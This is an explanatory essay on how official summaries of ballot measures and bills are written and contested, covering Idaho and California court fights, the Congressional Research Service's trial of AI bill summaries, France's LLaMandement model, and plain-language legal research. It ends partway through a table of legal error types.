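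The officials corrected those errors, and the two statements grew from 76 words to 105. The sponsors objected that the new statements were no longer concise and still omitted the felony penalties in current law, according to KIVI-TV's *Idaho Supreme Court approves state's revised Prop 1 ballot language*. The officials also changed "the unborn" to "preborn children". Justice Zahn dissented, noting that the new term appears neither in the state's abortion statutes nor in the rest of the ballot wording. The other four justices approved the new version. The law requires these statements to be clear and concise but does not expressly require neutrality, so the "no" statement could become more faithful and more slanted in the same revision.

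### An accurate effect that one side calls slant

Proposition 39, on California's November 2026 ballot, would require voters to identify themselves each time they vote. Those voting in person would present government-issued identification, and those voting by mail would write on the envelope the last four digits of an identification number they had chosen for their registration. Officials could count a ballot only after verifying the voter's identity.

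California's attorney general writes one title for the petition that people sign and another for the ballot. In September 2025 Rob Bonta, a Democrat, titled the petition "Establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements." In July 2026, though the measure hadn't changed, he titled it "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification" on the ballot.

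Supporters sued, and set out four complaints in Californians for Voter ID's *Verified Petition for Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026).

- The new title was inaccurate, because the measure controls which ballots officials count and doesn't stop anyone from casting one. Most Californians vote by mail and wouldn't have to present identification to anybody.
- The ballot label left out the officials' duty to maintain accurate voter lists and check citizenship.
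- Bonta's earlier title had described the same text neutrally under the same legal standard.
- The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst had also found neutral words, writing that voters would have to "present additional identifying information". Bonta had used only 61 of the 75 words allowed for the label, so lack of space was no excuse.

Bonta's lawyers replied in the California Attorney General's *Answer to Verified Petition for Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) that the measure covers both casting and counting, and that a ballot officials aren't allowed to count isn't a vote in any useful sense. They accused the supporters of wanting voters to see the rule that voting requires identification, but "not its consequence", that a vote cast without identification won't count.

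They also denied that Bonta had invented the wording for this campaign. His office's records showed that six of eight earlier voter-identification initiatives over twenty years had received similar descriptions. Attorney General Jerry Brown wrote in 2009 that one of them "prohibits citizens from voting at the polls" without photo identification, and Kamala Harris used "prohibits" in 2013. This is good evidence that the wording was not a last-minute trick, but weaker evidence that it was neutral, since Brown and Harris were also Democrats.

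In *Californians for Voter ID v. Weber* (2026), Judge Jennifer Rockwell of Sacramento County Superior Court upheld the title. She found that someone without identification could not properly cast a ballot in person, and that voting includes having one's vote counted. If supporters disliked the "prohibitive framing", she wrote, their objection was to "the provisions of the measure itself". She gave no weight to the earlier title because state law allows the two titles to differ.

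California judges may change such wording only on "clear and convincing proof" that it is false, misleading or otherwise unlawful. Rockwell therefore decided that Bonta's title was within his discretion, which does not require it to be the most neutral title available. She also set aside the supporters' best evidence of slant, which was that Bonta had not used the word "prohibits" ten months earlier.

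Bonta has the stronger argument on accuracy for in-person voting, because "requires identification to vote" and "prohibits voting without identification" rule out the same thing. His title is less accurate for mail voters, who cast about 13 million of the state's 16 million ballots in November 2024. Few people would say that writing four digits on an envelope is "presenting" identification. The lines below the title explain the procedure, so the problem is more a misleading title than a false summary.

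The word "citizens" is harder to defend as neutral. The measure's identification rule refers to "the voter", and only citizens can vote in California, except in a few local school board elections. The word therefore adds almost nothing about who would be affected, but it suggests that the measure takes something from people entitled to it. The opponents' argument in the official voter guide, California Secretary of State's *Proposition 39*, includes the heading "BLOCKS CITIZENS FROM VOTING". Whoever used the phrase first, the official title is now very close to one campaign's slogan. The earlier title also had this problem, because "voter identification" is how the supporters describe their own measure.

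Rockwell's reasoning is least convincing on the citizenship checks. She accepted that the duty to verify citizenship reflected existing law, so Bonta could leave it out. But the Legislative Analyst lists it among Proposition 39's requirements, and says the legislature would have to define which "best efforts" are enough. Under current practice, as the analyst describes it, officials remove people who have died or gone to prison, and citizens attest to their own status under penalty of perjury. The duty is vague but new, and Bonta could have mentioned it within the fourteen words the label had left.

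### What a model would write about Proposition 39

A model with instructions to keep to the text might produce this:

> In-person voters would have to show government-issued identification. Mail voters would write four digits from a registered identification number on the envelope. Officials could count a ballot only after verifying who cast it. They would also have to keep accurate voter lists, use their best efforts to check citizenship and report their progress every year. The state would provide free voter ID cards on request.

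This is accurate, and neither campaign would find much in it to quote. But it presents the duty to keep accurate lists as if it were new, which is the fault Green found in the Amendment 4 summary. It also doesn't explain how people identify themselves now, so a reader can't tell how much would change.

With instructions to state the effects, the model might write:

> A signature would no longer be enough to vote. Officials would reject a mail ballot if the digits on its envelope didn't match the voter's registration, and people without government-issued identification could not vote in person. Officials would have to start checking voters' citizenship, using methods the legislature has not yet defined. The changes would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars a year.

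This tells voters more about how the measure would affect them. It is also less welcome to supporters, even though it avoids "prohibits citizens". The burdens are legal effects, so they are easy to state with confidence. The main benefit that supporters claim, greater trust in elections, is a prediction, and a cautious author would leave it out. A rule that admits only legal and probable effects may therefore disadvantage any measure whose burdens are certain and whose benefits are disputed. The same rule would favor a measure that hands out money now and has uncertain long-term costs.

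A further option is to state the effect that both sides accept and then attribute the rest:

> A ballot would count only if the voter showed government-issued identification in person or wrote matching digits on the mail envelope. Officials would also have to use their best efforts to check voters' citizenship. Supporters say the measure would increase trust in elections. Opponents say it would block eligible citizens from voting.

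The first sentence relies on a point both sides' filings share. The supporters argued that a voter without identification could still cast a ballot, but they conceded that officials would not count it without verification. Bonta's lawyers said the same about counting. A model could look for such concessions in court papers or campaign arguments and use them to write the unattributed part of a summary. The state's admission about the sales tax "plan" would have served the same purpose for Amendment 5.

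Attribution also lets the reader see the supporters' main reason, which the effects version leaves out, without presenting it as fact. But it takes more space. Although the two attributed sentences are short, the draft would exceed California's 75-word limit once the author added the cost estimate that every label must include. A chatbot has no such limit, so attribution works better there than on a printed ballot.

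The bigger risk is that a model will use "supporters say" to pass on unchecked claims. According to the voter guide, no official agency has checked the campaigns' arguments for accuracy. In the guide, supporters claim that voting has increased in every state that requires identification and provides it free to those who need it, while opponents claim that Texas threw out twelve times as many mail ballots as California after adopting a similar rule. Either claim could be false even if a model attributed it correctly. A model should check factual claims like these before repeating them, and keep attribution for predictions and value judgments. It would also have to decide who speaks for each side, which is harder for an obscure bill with no official arguments.

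## Whether a model should write official summaries

On June 25, 2026, Karen Donfried, the director of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), told the Committee on House Administration that AI models weren't ready to take over the agency's bill summaries. CRS had spent two years testing six models on about 1,000 bills. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) reported that less than 3 percent of the results met the agency's standards of accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity.

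Accuracy and relevance mostly concern fidelity, and objectivity concerns neutrality. Coherence depends on whether the reader can follow the summary.

Such a low pass rate is hard to interpret. The French finance ministry tested a related task a few years earlier and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

### The case for accountable experts

CRS promises Congress work that is nonpartisan, objective, authoritative, confidential and on time. In excerpts that the Committee on House Administration published, Donfried admitted that speed can conflict with the other values. When a deadline is too short for a full memo, she said, staff send a narrower answer, but "whatever we give you is going to be accurate". When a member asked how AI could help offices answer constituents faster, Donfried advised asking CRS first because she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models".

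Donfried said it was crucial to keep a "highly skilled human in the loop", and part of her case doesn't depend on how good the models are. Members of both parties rely on the same Congressional Research Service (CRS) summary, and the law guarantees the agency's research independence. If an analyst misreads a bill, a supervisor can ask why, and Congress can call the director to a hearing. Somebody at CRS would also have to answer for a model's mistake, but may not be able to explain it.

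Shortly before the hearing, a summary of one of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's amendments reached the House Rules Committee with the phrase "Claude responded" still in it, FedScoop reports. Apparently nobody had read it closely. Luna said afterward, the day before the hearing, that "most staff" use AI.

In fiscal 2025, CRS gave its staff an AI tool that summarizes public comments on proposed regulations, according to the budget request of its parent agency, the Library of Congress (2026). But analysts use those summaries as input for their own work, while a bill summary appears on Congress.gov under CRS's name, and few readers are likely to check it against the bill.

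Answering to Congress also puts pressure on CRS to avoid conclusions. *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, an issue of the newsletter First Branch Forecast, recounts how CRS managers told staff in 2004 to be "neutral" in public, which staff criticized as an order to "take no positions and reach no conclusions". In 2012, CRS withdrew an analyst's report on tax policy after some members disliked its findings, and later reissued it with the same conclusions but some softer language. Both episodes concern research rather than bill summaries, but the same pressure would encourage a summary writer to restate a bill's provisions without explaining their effects. A model has no career to protect, but the company that trained it does have to please customers and regulators.

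### What the CRS test can and can't show

The test grew out of a backlog. In March 2024 Robert Newlen, then the interim director of CRS, told a House panel that he hoped models could take over some of the summary work so that staff could spend more time on analysis. FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries* also reports that CRS checked some of the AI summaries Politico had begun offering its subscribers, and quotes Newlen as saying they "did not pass the test".

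Newlen (2026), who by May 2026 was the acting Librarian of Congress, gave the number of summaries as 3,000 in his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Robert R. Newlen*. At that total, fewer than 90 summaries were acceptable. Each bill got about three summaries on average, so most bills can't have gone to all six models.

Neither Newlen's statement nor FedScoop's report of the hearing identifies the models, gives separate results for each, explains what made a summary acceptable, or indicates whether CRS scored its own analysts' drafts the same way.

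These gaps affect what the result means. If "acceptable" meant ready to publish without changes, many analysts' first drafts might fail too. If it meant free of serious errors, the result is damning. The number of standards also makes some difference. A summary with an even chance of meeting each of four independent standards would meet all four only about 6 percent of the time. To get below 3 percent, the chance on each would have to fall to about 42 percent. In practice the standards are related, and a strict enough test of accuracy could account for nearly all the failures by itself.

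The six models tested are probably also out of date. According to Newlen, CRS turned to a different approach after the test and planned it in detail in the first half of fiscal 2026, which ended in March. Most of the models must therefore have been available by late 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

Both officials cited the 3 percent figure while asking Congress for money. Newlen said that the Library had been working "within the constraints" of existing public models and needed its own platform, where it could train models on its own data. A bad result from public models strengthens that request. This doesn't suggest the figure is wrong, but it does make it more important to see the scoring rule.

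### The French model for amendments

Members of the French parliament can propose almost unlimited amendments to a bill, and sometimes use them to obstruct it. The finance bill for 2024 attracted about 5,400. Civil servants have to prepare a memorandum on each one for the minister who will respond in the debate, and every memorandum begins with a factual summary. *LaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaMandement, a model that the French tax administration trained to write those summaries.

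The officials wanted each summary to be one neutral sentence that began with a verb and kept the legal vocabulary and the important figures. One of their examples was "Abolish the real estate wealth tax". One amendment raised the annual limit on tax-free payments from employers to staff who cycle or share cars to work, from €800 to €1,000. It also changed two smaller amounts and added a tobacco tax to cover the lost revenue. Its sponsors attached a paragraph saying the change would encourage responsible travel. The summary should describe the legal change and leave out that advocacy.

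The developers started with a version of Llama, Meta's openly available model, that has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that determine a model's output). They then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on 15,397 amendments to bills from 2023, each with a summary by a civil servant. To save computing power, they trained only a small set of added parameters, equal to about 0.4 percent of the model.

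Ten experienced tax drafters then scored summaries of 30 other amendments from 0 to 20, without knowing who or what had written them. LLaMandement averaged 15.1 and the civil servants 16.5. A model from 2020 averaged 4.9.

Gesnouin and colleagues describe this as "matching the robustness of a specialized legal drafter". That is a little generous, and some of LLaMandement's summaries were bad despite its high average. Its marks averaged 15.1 out of 20 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 6.8, which is possible only if some marks were below 6. The civil servants' marks had a standard deviation of 5.2, so some must have been below 9. However, drafters on the panel wrote some of the human summaries and may have recognized and favored their own work, so the real gap could be smaller than it looks.

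Without any fine-tuning, the larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Llama did slightly better than LLaMandement. It averaged 15.5 when its prompt included a few good summaries to imitate, and 13.9 when it didn't. Fine-tuning therefore gave the ministry a smaller, cheaper model of about the same quality. This only modestly supports the Library of Congress's hope that training on legislative data will make its summaries more accurate.

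There is little evidence about the model's neutrality. The developers tested for political bias by giving the model English prompts about ideologies such as socialism and conservatism and counting hurtful words in its replies. This test could detect insults aimed at one side, but it would not detect a summary that describes a French tax amendment in the sponsor's preferred terms.

### Why the two tests came out so differently

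| | CRS | French tax administration |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Whole bills | Amendments of about two pages |
| Summary | Published on Congress.gov | One sentence in a minister's file |
| Model | Six, unnamed | One fine-tuned model, with others for comparison |
| Reviewers | Not stated | Ten tax drafters, who didn't know the author |
| Measure | Share meeting the agency's standards | Average mark out of 20 |
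| Staff summaries scored too | Not stated | Yes |
| Result | Under 3 percent | 15.1, against 16.5 for staff |

The French task was easier than summarizing a whole bill. Many amendments make one main change, and a sentence stating that change and its figure leaves little room for error. A bill can run to hundreds of pages and amend dozens of laws, so whoever summarizes it has to choose what to leave out. LLaMandement was also trained on thousands of summaries written by the same kind of civil servants who later graded its own.

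The scoring method may matter even more. Suppose that 80 of 100 summaries contain one small slip and score 9 out of 10, while the other 20 are poor and score 4. The average is 8, or 16 on the French scale, which is almost as good as the civil servants' mark. Under a rule that allows no slips, the pass rate would be zero, so the same summaries could be acceptable to the French ministry and unacceptable to CRS.

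The reviewers were also assessing different uses. The French drafters were judging an aid for people like themselves, who would check the output before a minister used it. CRS seems to have asked whether a model could produce a finished summary "out of the gate", as Donfried put it.

### Bills that would otherwise have no summary

The first argument for letting models write official summaries is the backlog. FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform* reports that members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in this Congress by May 2026, or about 10,500 a year. Newlen said this was more than a 12-person staff could handle. CRS published 5,407 summaries in fiscal 2025, or about 450 per staff member.

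CRS concentrates on bills that are about to get a vote. Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI* (2026) reports that CRS summarizes about 97 percent of these bills, usually a day before the vote. An AI model wrote the article, which also mistakes the full committee for a subcommittee, so the figure needs some caution. If it is right, nearly all the bills without summaries never reach the floor. Donfried said that CRS mostly needs help with those bills.

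Without a machine's summary, such a bill often has no official summary. People who want to know about it will then ask a chatbot, use a service like BillTrack50 or read the sponsor's press release. A summary from CRS's own system, with a clear label and a way to report mistakes, could well be better than any of these even if it were worse than an analyst's. The low pass rate doesn't show otherwise, because CRS compared the models with its own standards and not with what people read when CRS has published nothing.

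Using a model would also be cheap. The Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* describes a tool that Representative Keith Self's office built to summarize introduced bills for less than a dollar a run. At that price, summarizing all 14,000 bills would cost less than $14,000. But Steil gave no figures for the tool's accuracy. The tool also recommends floor strategies, which suits one member's office better than a body that serves both parties.

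Supporters of machine drafting can also point to the official summaries that courts have struck down, in Missouri and elsewhere. That record is embarrassing for elected officials, but it is little evidence of bias at CRS, whose staff are nonpartisan. Where partisan officials do write the summaries, there is no backlog, because every measure gets a title. Supporters can therefore cite volume as a reason to use a model for bills, and partisanship mostly for ballot measures. But a model wouldn't necessarily prevent partisan summaries, because an attorney general who wanted a slanted title could choose the instructions and ask for new drafts until one was suitable.

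### How much time human review would leave

One compromise is for a model to write the draft and an analyst to check it. Whether this saves time depends on the quality of the draft. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) relays a Politico report that lawmakers now send the House lawyers who draft legislation so much poor AI-written bill text that fixing it may take longer than starting from scratch. A summary should be easier to fix because it is shorter than a bill and has no legal force, but the analyst would still have to read the bill to find out what the summary left out.

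Suppose an analyst needs an hour to produce a summary: 40 minutes to read the bill and the laws it amends, and 20 minutes to write. With a machine draft, the analyst still reads for 40 minutes, then spends 5 minutes checking the draft. The job takes 45 minutes if the draft is good, and 65 if it is useless and the analyst has to write a new one. With a pass rate of 3 percent, the average is a little over 64 minutes, which is longer than the hour the job takes without a model.

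The times are invented, and most bad drafts would probably need repairs rather than a rewrite. Even if every draft were perfect, each summary would take 45 minutes instead of 60 if analysts still read every bill. CRS could produce about 7,200 summaries a year, still far fewer than the 10,500 bills it receives. To clear the backlog, it would have to hire more people, speed up the reading or publish some summaries without a full check.

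The two views conflict here. Donfried's "human in the loop" could mean an analyst who reads each bill, or one who looks over the draft and checks whatever seems odd. Requiring a full reading protects against omissions but leaves thousands of bills without a summary. A lighter check would cover more bills but could easily miss a false statement like the one about capital gains in Massachusetts, which looks wrong only to someone who has read the tax code.

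### Dividing up the work

CRS now plans to divide the job into steps and automate some of them. Donfried's first example was a tool that would predict which bills will reach the floor, so that analysts could start on those. An error in that prediction would waste some of an analyst's time but would not give the public false information.

The French tax administration had divided its work in much the same way. Fairly simple software assigned 94 percent of the 5,400 finance bill amendments to an office in under ten minutes. Another program compared the amendments with earlier ones and found a counterpart for about one in six, which let staff reuse earlier work. Only the summaries required a language model. CRS might save work in a similar way, since members often reintroduce bills that failed in an earlier Congress.

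The plan depends on the Library's request for $5.4 million a year for an AI platform, including about $1.6 million for CRS to hire five data scientists and pay for software. Donfried said that training a model on legislative data would have to wait for that funding, and Newlen warned that the plan would "very likely become obsolete" if CRS couldn't begin in fiscal 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* would give CRS $139.7 million in total, about $350,000 less than requested.

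During fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, CRS also intends to compare five commercial products: ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. The comparison is due to last twelve months, according to Legis1, a company that sells legislative data. It would be much more informative than the first test if reviewers also scored analysts' drafts, without knowing whether an analyst or a model had written each one, and if CRS recorded how long each draft took to correct. The companies will probably replace the models behind these products before the comparison ends. If CRS published its scoring rule and some of the scored summaries, other people could repeat the test on later models.

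## Whether plain words can carry legal meaning

Any analyst or model that summarizes a law has to assume that ordinary English can convey what the law does. Experiments by cognitive scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) seem to support this assumption. But two American tax law professors, Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, have collected cases in which the federal tax agency's plain-English explanations departed from the tax law. Both groups write about "plain language", but the MIT team rewords legal sentences without removing content, while Blank and Osofsky study explanations that also leave things out. A short summary usually has to reword the law and omit parts of it.

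### Rewriting a sentence without cutting it

Eric Martínez, a lawyer turned cognitive scientist, worked with Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson to find out what makes legal documents hard to read. Their 2022 study compared about 3.5 million words of contracts with newspapers, film scripts and academic articles, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Gibson's department. The contracts had far more center-embedding, which puts one clause in the middle of another, so the reader has to remember the first half of the outer clause until it resumes. They also had more passive verbs, words in capitals, and rare words that a common one could have replaced.

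One of the team's examples begins "In the event that any payment or benefit by the Company" and then spends 22 words defining "Total Payments" before it reaches the verb. The researchers moved the definition into separate sentences after the main one. Their revision keeps the event, its consequence, the definition and a cross-reference to another section. It is 51 words long, four more than the original, which is awkward for anyone who has to fit a measure into a ballot title.

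The team gave non-lawyers either the original passages or versions with some of these features changed, then tested how much they understood and remembered. Separating out the definitions helped most. It also helped to replace rare words, for example "lessee" with "tenant". Passive verbs and capitals did not make the text harder. In *What did I sign?*, another of the team's contract studies, people with more language experience understood the contracts better but remembered no more of them. The researchers found no sign that the benefit of plain English depended on that experience.

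They later gave the same tasks to lawyers, 105 of them according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* reports how much of the content each group could recall:

| Readers | Legal original | Plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlawyers | About 38% | 45 to 50% |
| Lawyers | About 45% | More than 50% |

Laypeople who read plain English remembered at least as much as lawyers who read legalese, but they still forgot half or more of what they had read. Plain English also improved comprehension, which matters more than memory for a voter who has the summary in front of them on the ballot.

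Gibson had expected lawyers to be so used to legalese that they no longer noticed how hard it was, but they did not recall the legalese and plain versions equally well. A second group of more than 100 lawyers then rated contract passages. They judged the plain versions better overall, just as enforceable and more likely to win a client's agreement, and were more willing to hire whoever had written them.

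Ken Adams, who wrote a manual on contract drafting, criticized the study in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*. He pointed out that the researchers had written each pair of passages to mean the same thing, so the answer to whether both were enforceable was obvious. He also thought the legalese was unusually bad because it included "scienter". He found that term in only 13 of the contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, compared with 3,742 for "negligence". Adams based his criticism on the one pair of passages that the published article shows.

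His most important objection is that the pair left out phrases such as "indemnify and hold harmless", which are common in contracts. People go to court over these phrases, and many lawyers believe they have special legal consequences. The experiment could hardly have included them, because a plain replacement might have changed the meaning and made the two versions no longer comparable. So the results show that plain wording helps readers once somebody has made sure that the meaning is the same, which is most of the work of writing a summary.

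In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) asked 80 people with no special training to write about crimes and their punishments, sometimes as lawmakers writing an official law and sometimes as tour guides explaining a country's laws to foreign visitors. Participants embedded more clauses when they wrote as lawmakers. In a separate experiment with 200 people, revising a draft in stages didn't increase the number of embedded clauses. The researchers concluded that official laws sound the way they do partly to signal authority, and that legislators could simplify them "without a loss or distortion of communicative content".

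The tour guide's task is similar to writing a ballot summary, so it is encouraging that ordinary people used simpler sentences for it without being told to. But Martínez and colleagues were counting embedded clauses, so an explanation that left out part of the crime would have scored just as well as a complete one.

Simpler statutes would reduce the need for summaries, but statutes don't seem to be getting simpler. Martínez (2024), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*, analyzed every law Congress passed from 1951 to 2022 and concluded that official efforts to simplify them had largely failed.

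### How the tax agency's plain English departs from the law

Since 2010, federal agencies have been legally required to write to the public in plain language. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2017) examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does this in its publications for taxpayers. "Simplexity" is their term for presenting complex law as simple without simplifying the law itself. They found that the IRS sometimes presented contested law as settled, added its own tests or interpretations, or left out exceptions or other parts of the law.

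In *Smart Takes*, Osofsky (2016) gives an example of a gloss. A flood damages the plumbing in a pizza shop, and the owner pays $6,000 to fix it. The shop usually spends about $3,000 a year on plumbing. The owner wants to know whether the $6,000 is deductible, and has heard that the cost of an "improvement" isn't. A business has to capitalize such a cost, which generally means spreading the deduction over several years.

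The governing Treasury regulation begins "Except as provided in paragraph (h) or paragraph (n)" and adds a third exception from a different section. It then requires taxpayers to capitalize the "related amounts" they paid to improve a "unit of property", and paragraph (g)(3) separately defines "related amounts". Few pizza shop owners would understand this. The IRS publication is much easier to read. It explains that "Improvements are generally major expenditures" and lists examples, including a new roof and new plumbing.

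An owner who spent twice the usual amount on plumbing would probably conclude that the repair was an improvement and not deduct the cost. That may well be wrong, because the regulations contain no "major expenditure" test and some of their examples suggest that the owner could deduct it.

Suppose the owner pays tax at 22 percent. Deducting the full $6,000 would save $1,320 this year. Someone who followed the publication would pay the government that money now and get it back slowly, as long as they remembered to claim the later deductions. An owner with a good accountant would be more likely to find the examples in the regulations and take the full deduction. Other IRS simplifications err in the taxpayer's favor, so the errors don't consistently favor the government.

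The IRS did write "generally", so readers can tell that some improvements might be cheap or some major expenses might not be improvements. But they could still think that the size of the bill is the legal test.

Osofsky reports that the IRS's simplifications also appear in training materials for tax professionals and in popular tax software. If a language model learned about tax from the web, its training data probably included the IRS's version of many rules far more often than the regulations behind them. If so, the model could repeat the IRS's version without qualification, and a quick search would seem to confirm it.

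### One legal sentence, reworded and then shortened

The sentence from the Treasury regulation shows how differently the two groups use the term "plain language". The MIT team's approach would take the definition out of the middle and break up the rest:

> If you pay to improve a unit of property that you own, you generally must capitalize the related amounts. Paragraph (g)(3) defines "related amounts". Paragraphs (h) and (n) and section 1.263(a)-1(f) contain exceptions.

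This keeps everything and is easier to follow, but the pizza shop owner still doesn't know what "capitalize" means, what counts as improving something or whether one of the exceptions applies. Those answers are in other paragraphs, so rewording this sentence can't supply them.

A summary for taxpayers would be more like this:

> You generally can't deduct the whole cost of improving your property in the year you pay it.

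The sentence now has only 17 words, and the owner can see why the question matters. But it has lost the definition and all three exceptions, so an owner who qualifies for one could give up a deduction needlessly. It's also still unclear whether fixing flooded pipes counts as "improving" the property, a gap the IRS filled with a test based on size.

A few more words would avoid the worst misunderstanding:

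> You generally can't deduct the whole cost of an improvement in the year you pay it, though there are exceptions. A large bill isn't always for an improvement.

This doesn't answer the owner's question either, but it is all in plain English and helps the owner avoid the wrong answer.

The two groups conflict less than they appear to. The MIT experiments don't support adding a test that the law doesn't contain, and *Simplexity* doesn't suggest that moving a definition to its own sentence is harmful. They do disagree about why law is hard to understand. Martínez largely attributes the difficulty to sentences that overload a reader's working memory, "as opposed to a mere lack of specialized legal knowledge". Blank and Osofsky think that much of it comes from exceptions and ambiguities in the law itself, and that only changing the law would remove them.

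Court cases over ballot summaries give some support to both sides. In Missouri's Amendment 5 summary, the sentence structure gave the words "and other purposes" an unintended meaning, which the kind of edit the MIT team recommends could have fixed. Such an edit would not have helped Massachusetts voters, because the tax code's link between capital gains and wages is fairly easy to read but wasn't in the petition.

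Ambiguity is even harder to handle. If judges haven't settled what a statutory term means, keeping the term preserves the ambiguity. An ordinary word will often fit one reading better than the other, which makes an open question look settled. The MIT team could avoid this problem by choosing passages with a clear meaning, but whoever summarizes a bill has to work with the text as it is. Legislators sometimes leave a term vague because they couldn't agree on anything more precise.

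### Who bears the cost

Taxpayers rely on plain-language IRS publications at their own risk, because these don't bind the agency. In *The Inequity of Informal Guidance*, Blank and Osofsky argue that this harms people without advisers whichever way the guidance errs. If it is too generous, an auditor can ignore it, and the taxpayer owes the extra tax and possibly a penalty. If it is too strict, the taxpayer pays too much. People with lawyers can instead claim the most favorable treatment the regulations reasonably allow, and they will often avoid a penalty even if they lose.

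This argument assumes that ordinary people misread the guidance in the ways that tax lawyers expect. *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026) tested that assumption on 2,191 US adults. Each person considered one of four tax situations and saw real or simulated IRS guidance as a publication, an answer from the agency's automated online tool, or a conversation with its helpline. Across the twelve resulting groups, the share of people who read the guidance in a way that was likely or possibly at odds with the law ranged from 29 to 95 percent.

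Depending on the group, between 53 and 75 percent of people with a mistaken or possibly mistaken reading of the guidance were "very" or "extremely" confident in it. In the two situations where the guidance could seem too generous, 41 and 48 percent of people thought the taxpayer would not face a penalty.

Cauble chose passages that were open to misreading, so these figures don't measure the error rate for IRS guidance in general. No group read the actual regulations, so the survey doesn't show whether people would have done even worse with those or would have realized that they didn't understand and asked someone.

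Legal experts would also not have predicted some of the misreadings. Cauble therefore suggests testing guidance on ordinary readers as well as having experts review it. The same advice applies to bill summaries, because an analyst who knows what a sentence is supposed to mean will find it hard to notice what else it could mean.

A voter who trusts a misleading ballot summary faces no penalty, but the whole state bears the consequences of the result. A trade association that cares about a measure will have a lawyer read the text, but most voters will rely on the summary, and many will feel sure they understand the measure.

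### Marking what the plain version leaves out

Blank and Osofsky would have the IRS keep using plain language. Their main proposal is that the agency "red-flag" its simplifications, so that readers know when the law is more complicated than the explanation. An outside body such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would review the flags to make sure they were meaningful. In their later work on inequity, they considered adding cross-references to the formal law and giving people who rely on the guidance more protection from penalties.

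Blank and Osofsky have also looked at simplifying the law itself. In *Simplicity Lost* (2022), they examined a 1998 statute meant to make Congress pay attention to the complexity of the tax bills it passed, and found that the IRS and Congress had neglected the statute's requirements since the early 2000s. Among other changes, they suggested that Congress examine where the IRS's descriptions depart from the law.

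Lawrence Zelenak's *The Uses and Abuses of Simplexity* (2017) replied to the original article in the same law journal's online edition. Zelenak disagreed on a few points but accepted all the main conclusions, including that some simplexity is inevitable when an agency explains "immensely complex tax laws" to general readers. Both sides therefore accept that an explanation for the public will leave out some of the complexity. An author can still control which parts to leave out and whether readers find out about the omissions.

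Length limits make it harder for plain words to carry legal meaning. Cauble (2019) noted that an agency may keep its guidance short by omitting details, caveats and exceptions. A 50-word ballot title has little room to warn readers about what is missing, but in an online summary a model could link each sentence to the section it describes and mark the sentences that leave out an exception.

Indicating who should read further is better than putting a general warning on every sentence. Nearly every law has exceptions, so readers would soon ignore such a warning, making it useless. In the invented rent bill, a tenant in a new building would learn from the six words "except homes under fifteen years old" that the limit doesn't apply yet, but would learn almost nothing from "exceptions apply."

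### What happens when a model is asked for simple language

Models may tend to leave out such warnings when a user asks for simple language. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define English words with more than one meaning, from a set of 164. GPT-4o mini, for example, described both the animal and the sports equipment when asked to define "bat", but mentioned only the animal when asked to use simple language.

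The researchers counted an answer as complete if it gave every meaning, mentioned that there were others, or asked which one the user meant. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the five models.

| Request | Complete answers | Answers that mentioned other meanings or asked for context |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary definition | 69–84% | 23–78% |
| Definition in simple language | 22–44% | 5–26% |
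| Explanation for a five-year-old | 1–16% | 0–10% |

When the models used simple language, they gave fewer of a word's meanings and fewer signs that any were missing. Blank and Osofsky found much the same fault in IRS publications. Simple language doesn't have to have this effect, since most children could follow the sentence "This word has other meanings." The simple answers were at roughly a seventh- to ninth-grade reading level, close to the eighth-grade level that Oklahoma requires of its ballot titles.

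This is only indirect evidence about legal terms, because the words were everyday ones presented without context, while a bill supplies context and often a definition. All five models are also well behind current models. Tests on legal text are a better guide to how often models get the law wrong.

The finding is most relevant to words that have both an ordinary meaning and a narrower legal one. When the models left meanings out, they tended to keep the most common one, which can easily be wrong in a statute. Many people would call new pipes an improvement to a pizza shop, but whether they are an "improvement" for tax purposes depends on the regulations. A model given the regulations should do better than one given only the word, but Ellinger and colleagues didn't test that.

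Reminding the models that some words have more than one meaning raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate of complete answers in simple language by 39 percentage points, and the other models improved too. But with the same reminder, GPT-4o mini did 17 points worse on ordinary definitions. For a bill, a similar instruction might ask the model to list every term with a legal definition and check that definition before replacing the term. The list would have to include terms defined in the laws that the bill amends.

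## How often models misstate the law

No published test seems to give a trustworthy error rate for current models' summaries of bills. CRS reported how many machine-written summaries met all its standards, but that figure doesn't show how many misstated a bill. Other researchers have tested models on laws already in force. Their results vary with the model, the kinds of mistake they counted and whether the model was given the law's text.

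### Six legal errors

Most legal errors in short versions of a law fit one of the types below.

| Error | What the law provides | What a faulty summary would tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped exception | The invented rent bill exempts homes under fifteen years old | No landlord could raise a sitting tenant's rent by more than 5 percent in twelve months |
| "May" turned into "must" | Missouri's Amendment 5 would let legislators tax haircuts | Customers would pay sales tax on haircuts |
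| Wrong scope or date | The rent bill protects sitting tenants | The limit would also cover new tenants |
| Lost definition | For federal unemployment tax, a shop that hires one helper for a single day usually isn't an "employer" | Any shop that hires a helper must pay the tax |
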